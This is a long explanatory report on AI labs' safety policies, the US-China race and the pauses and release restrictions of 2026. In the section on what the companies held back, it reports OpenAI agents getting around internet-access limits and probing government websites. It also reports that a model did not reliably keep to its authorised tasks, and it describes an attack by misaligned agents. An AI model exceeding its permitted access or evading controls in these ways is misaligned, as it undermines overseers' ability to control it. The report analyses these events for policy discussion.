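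Version 2 still applied on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI may replace it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the planned changes as a rewrite, while OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. These laws may turn out to be a firmer commitment than the company's own policy, which it can rewrite when a rival cuts corners.

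### Should a safety rule give way to competition?

The companies' main argument is that a careful developer that stops alone only lets careless ones take the lead. Customers, investors and researchers would move to its rivals, and the world would get equally powerful AI from people who worry less about it. Kaplan defended loosening Anthropic's policy on these grounds. The argument holds only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and people at every company have reasons to believe that theirs is.

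Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a narrower argument, that if a rival has already released a dangerous system, Anthropic's own would add little to the risk. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much less convincing for the danger that a model escapes human control, because each model is then a new source of danger. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second almost doubles the risk, from 5% to 9.75%.

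Critics reply that a rule with exceptions for competition fails when people need it most. The exceptions apply when the race is close, which is also when rivals are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic, for example, now promises to pause only when it has a significant lead. That condition may hardly ever be met, since the median leader in Epoch AI's table kept its place for only about seven weeks. If every company adopted the same rule and the race stayed close, none would pause, however dangerous the models became.

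A stricter promise can also fail, as when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Admitting in advance what a company would do under pressure has some value, because governments can then plan for it. Conditional promises can also help slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see and respond to what the other does. But this requires companies to promise restraint in return for restraint, and OpenAI's 2025 clause covers only what happens if a rival behaves badly.

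OpenAI's leaders have since used firmer language. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, called the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A week later, Altman wrote that no American competitive pressure should justify recklessness or let capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring (reported in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança*, 2026). His wording leaves room for an exception if the pressure comes from abroad. Neither statement changed the text of the clause.

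### Grades from outside

In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies from A to F on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that is at least as capable as people.

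The French nonprofit SaferAI published its own ratings that month, based on how well each company identifies, analyses and manages risks. Anthropic again came first, with 35%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. But Meta, at 22%, ranked slightly above Google DeepMind, at 20%, the reverse of their order in the index. Both sets of graders gave even the best companies poor marks, and the order of the lower-ranked companies depends on what the graders count.

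Graders can score only what they can see, so a company can improve its mark by publishing more, without making its models safer. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaign group, and Tegmark is one of the critics of OpenAI's framework, although the institute left the grading to its panel. Grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's C+ was based partly on a safety framework that included a pledge to pause, and the company withdrew that pledge seven months later.

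## Rivalry between the United States and China

American AI companies often defend their speed by arguing that if the United States slows down, Chinese companies will catch up and an authoritarian state may end up with the most powerful AI. Fear of China might change how soon American companies release models and how carefully they test them, or it might mainly give them a reason to oppose rules they would dislike anyway.

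For a company choosing a release date, other American companies probably matter more than Chinese ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. If one of them delayed a model by three months, another American company would probably overtake it before a Chinese one did. Chinese competition is more relevant to measures that would slow the whole American industry at once, such as a federal law.

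### The argument for speed

The argument for moving fast is that a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules for the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, which a dictatorship could use for conquest abroad and total control at home.

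These are forecasts, and critics also dispute the reasoning. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and does not by itself make it a threat to others. The comparison also depends on how dangerous it is to hurry. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, winning the race by hurrying could be as bad for Americans as losing it, because an AI that nobody controls doesn't serve the country that built it.

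Under this argument, the United States can slow down only by about the length of its lead over China, which is short. Xataka reported that in early 2025 Amodei hoped to use export controls to keep a two-year lead and use part of that time for safety work. He now describes a lead at most half that long. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. By his figures, the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down by that much, unless China slowed down too.

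### How far behind is China?

The main estimates come from Amodei, Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body that tests frontier models, and the American think tank IFP. They measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Chinese models against those of the leading US companies | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, by country | Chinese models against the US frontier, by date of public release | About 7 months on average |
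| Epoch AI, by openness | Open models against closed ones | About 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| IFP | The lead that America's extra computing power should produce | About 13 months |

Amodei sees his own company's unreleased models, but he also campaigns for export controls, and a short lead makes those controls seem more urgent. The British range covers one skill, so it can't show who leads in others.

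Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models. People often treat it as the gap between China and the United States because many of the best open models are Chinese, but American companies can also publish open models, and Chinese companies can keep their best ones closed. The figure is most useful for judging how soon a dangerous capability will become available to everyone, including criminals.

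Even the comparison by country may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It suggests adding about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month figure to correct for this.

ChinaTalk also asks how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American progress. IFP estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP calculates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. They also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that becomes cheaper a few months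 after American companies first buy it.

### What a slowdown would cost

Slowing American AI progress would also slow China's if much of China's progress depends on it. If US companies held every new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from those models, so the real gap might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that a release delay would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. This is much less certain when Chinese companies learn through espionage, because a spy can steal a model before its release.

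A limit on computing power would shorten the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each of its four doublings accounts for a little over three months. By this rough calculation, US companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead by roughly four to seven months, which might be most of it.

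Both calculations assume that the relationship between computing power and progress stays the same. If AI systems soon speed up AI research greatly, a month's delay at the wrong moment could reduce the US lead by much more than estimated. Still, the estimates show that the United States doesn't necessarily lose a month of lead for every month it slows down.

### What companies do differently because of China

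The clearest changes concern access to models. In February 2026, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by the developer MiniMax. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90 to 99% in the data harvested. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These figures are the companies' own assessments of their defences, and resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries.

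The threat of theft can also slow a company down. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's prospectus said the company delayed pretraining to protect the new model's weights.

There is less evidence that fear of China shortens testing. The most direct example is Qi's claim that DeepSeek's R1 led companies across the industry to speed up. But cheap Chinese models are also commercial competitors, and a company might react the same way to a cheap model from another country.

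China comes up more often in arguments about policy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei uses the same rivalry to argue for trade restrictions and, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three bills on the subject: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such restrictions would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want them, apart from any political one.

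### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, replying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's response was also hostile. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge).

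The Indian Express reported that Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and overseas data centres. He argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a request to fall further behind before talks begin.

The two governments have nevertheless started talking. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and that it was to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)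 reports that the two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump opposed global rules at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's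 statement that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI, but they do show that Trump's refusal in September did not rule out later cooperation. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced tighter export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures.

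Trump has also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them. KJZZ reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours chip sales to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Their disagreement suggests that not everyone in the administration believes the country with the best AI will win everything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

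Governments can also use their position as customers to put pressure on AI companies. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

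Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the second law required Anthropic to have acted with bad intent, but the majority disagreed.

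Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

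The dispute concerns what the military may do with a model, so it is poor evidence that Washington makes companies release models sooner. But it could make safeguards more expensive for every company that wants government contracts. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the court in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also thought the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. The rivalry can therefore be used to argue for leaving a company's safeguards alone.

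### A race between two states

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can also represent two countries. The leading country can maintain a safety level of up to d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the two.

Enmity between companies is probably well below 1, because a company that comes second can still earn money. A government that expects its rival to dominate the world may consider defeat as bad as a disaster, which makes enmity equal to 1. The leader's safety level is then no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If better relations reduced enmity to 0.5, the leader could double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

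In this model, export controls could raise or lower safety. They help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured enmity between states.

A race between states also differs from a race between firms in other ways. A government can force all its companies to follow the same safety rule, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Neither government chooses a single national safety level. American companies compete with one another, so they could neglect safety even if China were years behind. The model also leaves out war, which a losing country might threaten or start.

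### Could the two countries agree to slow down?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing endangers both countries. The United States might lose the race. Either side might start a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and both could believe they were stronger. A country might also be quick to use its nuclear weapons if it feared its rival was about to neutralise them. Both countries could lose control of the AI they had built. The paper adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so by rushing ahead.

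According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it plans to follow American models closely and adopt AI faster in factories and weapons. If this is right, China is unlikely to race ahead as soon as the United States slows down. But this strategy suits a country that is behind, and China could change it if it saw a chance to take the lead.

Lifland accepts that the American lead is short, but concludes that the United States should pause AI research and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the necessary safety work would take years, much longer than the lead would last. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would begin with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and mandatory testing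 before release. A shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow.

The usual objection to an agreement between the United States and China is that neither side could tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors could count the chips in a known data centre, but they would find it much harder to establish what the chips were being used for, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm likewise had more reason to break away if its rival would notice late. Narrow agreements would be easier to check. For instance, anyone can test a Chinese open model after its release, although this wouldn't reveal whether the company had tested it beforehand.

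How much cheating a deal could survive depends partly on who is ahead. Suppose both countries stopped while the United States was seven months in front, and inspectors needed three months to detect a violation. If China cheated, it would still be about four months behind when inspectors caught it. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow to ten months. China would therefore have at least as much reason as the United States to demand strict inspections. This calculation would fail if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, because three months of secret work could then produce far more than three months of ordinary progress.

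## Delays, restricted releases and pauses in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted or postponed the release of a frontier model, and Anthropic and OpenAI also put off training, all without any binding agreement with their rivals. These decisions show that competition does not always prevent frontier developers from holding back models they could sell.

### What the companies held back

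Most of the dates and reasons in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Date (2026) | What the company held back | Duration | Reason given | Cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public | A large part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Mythos 5.2 came out in November |
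| August | OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Tighter controls after the attack on Hugging Face | Unknown | GPT-6 Astra went to selected customers on 3 September |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had better safeguards | Agents had got past limits on their access | Real, according to OpenAI, but unquantified | New models by late November |
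| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably keep to its authorised tasks | At most two months without a new flagship | Astra 6.2 by late November |
| From 30 September | Google: wider access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | "Very substantial", according to Amodei | More than 18,000 security fixes |

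The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company giving up sales. Anthropic announced the model in April and called it too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, which is a large loss in an industry where the lead changes so often. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he published it in October, shortly before Anthropic sold shares. The restriction also didn't fully work, because an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

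OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Path to Astra*, the company wrote that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

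The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped a training run on 20 September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI stopped after its own controls had failed. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, that the pause had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

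On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Many business customers would not want such a model either, so OpenAI probably gave up less than if it had shelved a model that worked well. OpenAI had released two successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by the time of thezvi's Thanksgiving newsletter in late November.

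Google's case is the weakest evidence of restraint. Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) that Google at first restricted access to Argon. But companies also limit access to new products when they are short of computing power or want to try them on a few customers, so the restriction alone doesn't show that Google gave up anything for safety.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered more than pretraining. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also paused general releases and postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000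 problems in its internal systems. It is hard to judge this number without knowing how serious the problems were.

### The releases that continued

Customers saw few signs of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Early in November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

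Companies can hold back a release and still use the model themselves. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A private model can still cause accidents inside the company or help to build a stronger one.

### Amodei's first essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage online.

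Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so safety researchers could have learned little from them in the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers can now study it.

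Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators could also confirm to each company that its rivals were keeping to any later agreement.

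Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping their export controls. Amodei didn't think these steps had to happen strictly in order. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators worked on a law, because laws take time.

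Anthropic and OpenAI quickly committed to the evaluators, the only part of the plan to receive such a commitment. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, disagreed.

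In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Limited access matters most for internal deployment, which customers and journalists can't observe.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR also tested Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began before it.

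METR compared how fast benchmark scores grew before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Scores grew about 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all its evidence, METR estimated a speedup of about two times, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

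In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's model documents was about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the extra speed to AI, about 80% according to Tech Trenches. Most of the gain came from AI assisting human researchers, who remained in charge. METR also used interviews and informal polls, in which staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

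Models could be improving only about twice as fast even with a twelvefold gain for staff. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes into waiting for experiments and training runs, which AI can't shorten. If the other half takes one twelfth as long, the whole process is about 1.85 times as fast. The staff figures are also guesses about how people would have worked without AI, and METR itself considered this evidence very hard to interpret.

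The benchmark results also have limits, since they measure tasks with clear instructions and a checkable answer. A software developer who writes Tech Trenches complained that several Claude models had become less useful to him over the same period. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish said the redactions were necessary to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing others how to go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's conclusions.

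If Anthropic makes twice as much progress in a year as it used to, stopping all research for six weeks would reduce that progress by about 12%, to almost 1.8 times what it was before. The delay of 30 November was narrower, affecting only pretraining.

### The second essay and the waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to carry out risk assessments, admit embedded evaluators, and let government agencies or licensed organisations test their models. The government could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would also impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

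Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before the company used it to help build the next one. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running out of control. He described Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment.

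Such a wait has little effect when each generation takes many months, but a much larger one when generations come quickly. If a company needs 180 days to build each new model with help from the last one, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8% longer. If AI later cuts the development time to 20 days, the company could build 18 generations a year without a wait, about 11 with a 14-day wait, and about four with a 75-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because staff would keep working with the older model during the wait.

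Lifland, whose organisation is the AI Futures Project, published estimates from a more detailed model. They are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

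The estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also estimates, using his model, that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both claims can be true, because six weeks can decide which company leads and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

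These delays fall far short of the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. He estimates that the legal waiting period would gain two to five months, less than even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The power to block models could add more time, depending on where the government sets the thresholds. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because he expects endless disputes about whether a given model is safe enough. He supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

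### OpenAI's proposals for shared limits

In September, Altman described his own version of pacing. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said older policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had focused too much on finished models. He accepted that pacing meant OpenAI would move more slowly than it could, but he ruled out stopping.

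On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to measure how far companies had gone. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. Its logarithm, which OpenAI tracks, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave one token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, L would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. A better model has a lower L.

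The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* listed the levels at which OpenAI had seen new abilities. The middle column converts each level into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
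| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Small gains in prediction have therefore come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Companies now rely partly on reading the reasoning that models write down, and he expects such methods to become less reliable. Developing a successor to them is one milestone that could allow companies to move past the first limit.

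According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself listed weaknesses of the measure, including that companies use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures illustrate the second problem. As thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

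The proposal also lacks the details that would make it binding. It doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Still, OpenAI gave its rivals useful information by publishing the figures. It may also have benefited, because a chart of rapid progress can impress investors.

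Altman and Brockman published their essay on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches reported that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and had asked every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. The essay specifies no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI also argued in it that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A limit that applied to every company would fit that view better than one company withdrawing from competition.

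### The White House accord and antitrust law

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could make safety failures more visible, but it does not limit how fast a company develops AI. Altman has since suggested using the companies' promise to set common standards as a starting point for discussing perplexity.

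Antitrust law makes stronger agreements risky because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no new models for three months, customers would have to keep using older models, and none of the three companies would risk losing them to the other two. The effect on customers would be much like that of a cartel, even if the companies acted for the sake of safety.

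Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its measurements and delay its own training without agreeing on anything with a rival. Pachocki's shared limits are harder to classify. Industries often set common technical standards, but a cap on capability also limits the quality of the product. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that each obey it haven't made a private deal to slow down.

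### Restraint, necessity or publicity

Security failures probably explain most of OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped training after its agents escaped their limits, and it shelved a model that failed its tests. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so pausing served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as the public interest. These cases are still evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a company from pausing, because OpenAI paused while Anthropic and Google were releasing new models. Pressure from staff, including an open letter and resignations, may also have contributed to the pauses.

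It is harder to argue that Anthropic had to delay pretraining, since Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay. But according to the company's prospectus, the purpose was to protect the new model's weights from theft. Those weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company with no concern for public safety would want to protect them. Amodei's other stated purpose, improving the model's alignment, is better evidence of restraint.

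Tech Trenches argues that publicity explains much of the delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk in October, then presented it as safety leadership after the listing. The company is also the only source for the original start date. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, according to WPXI, but the rise doesn't establish that investors liked the announcement. They had known about the delay for a month, so its cost should already have been in the price. The index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

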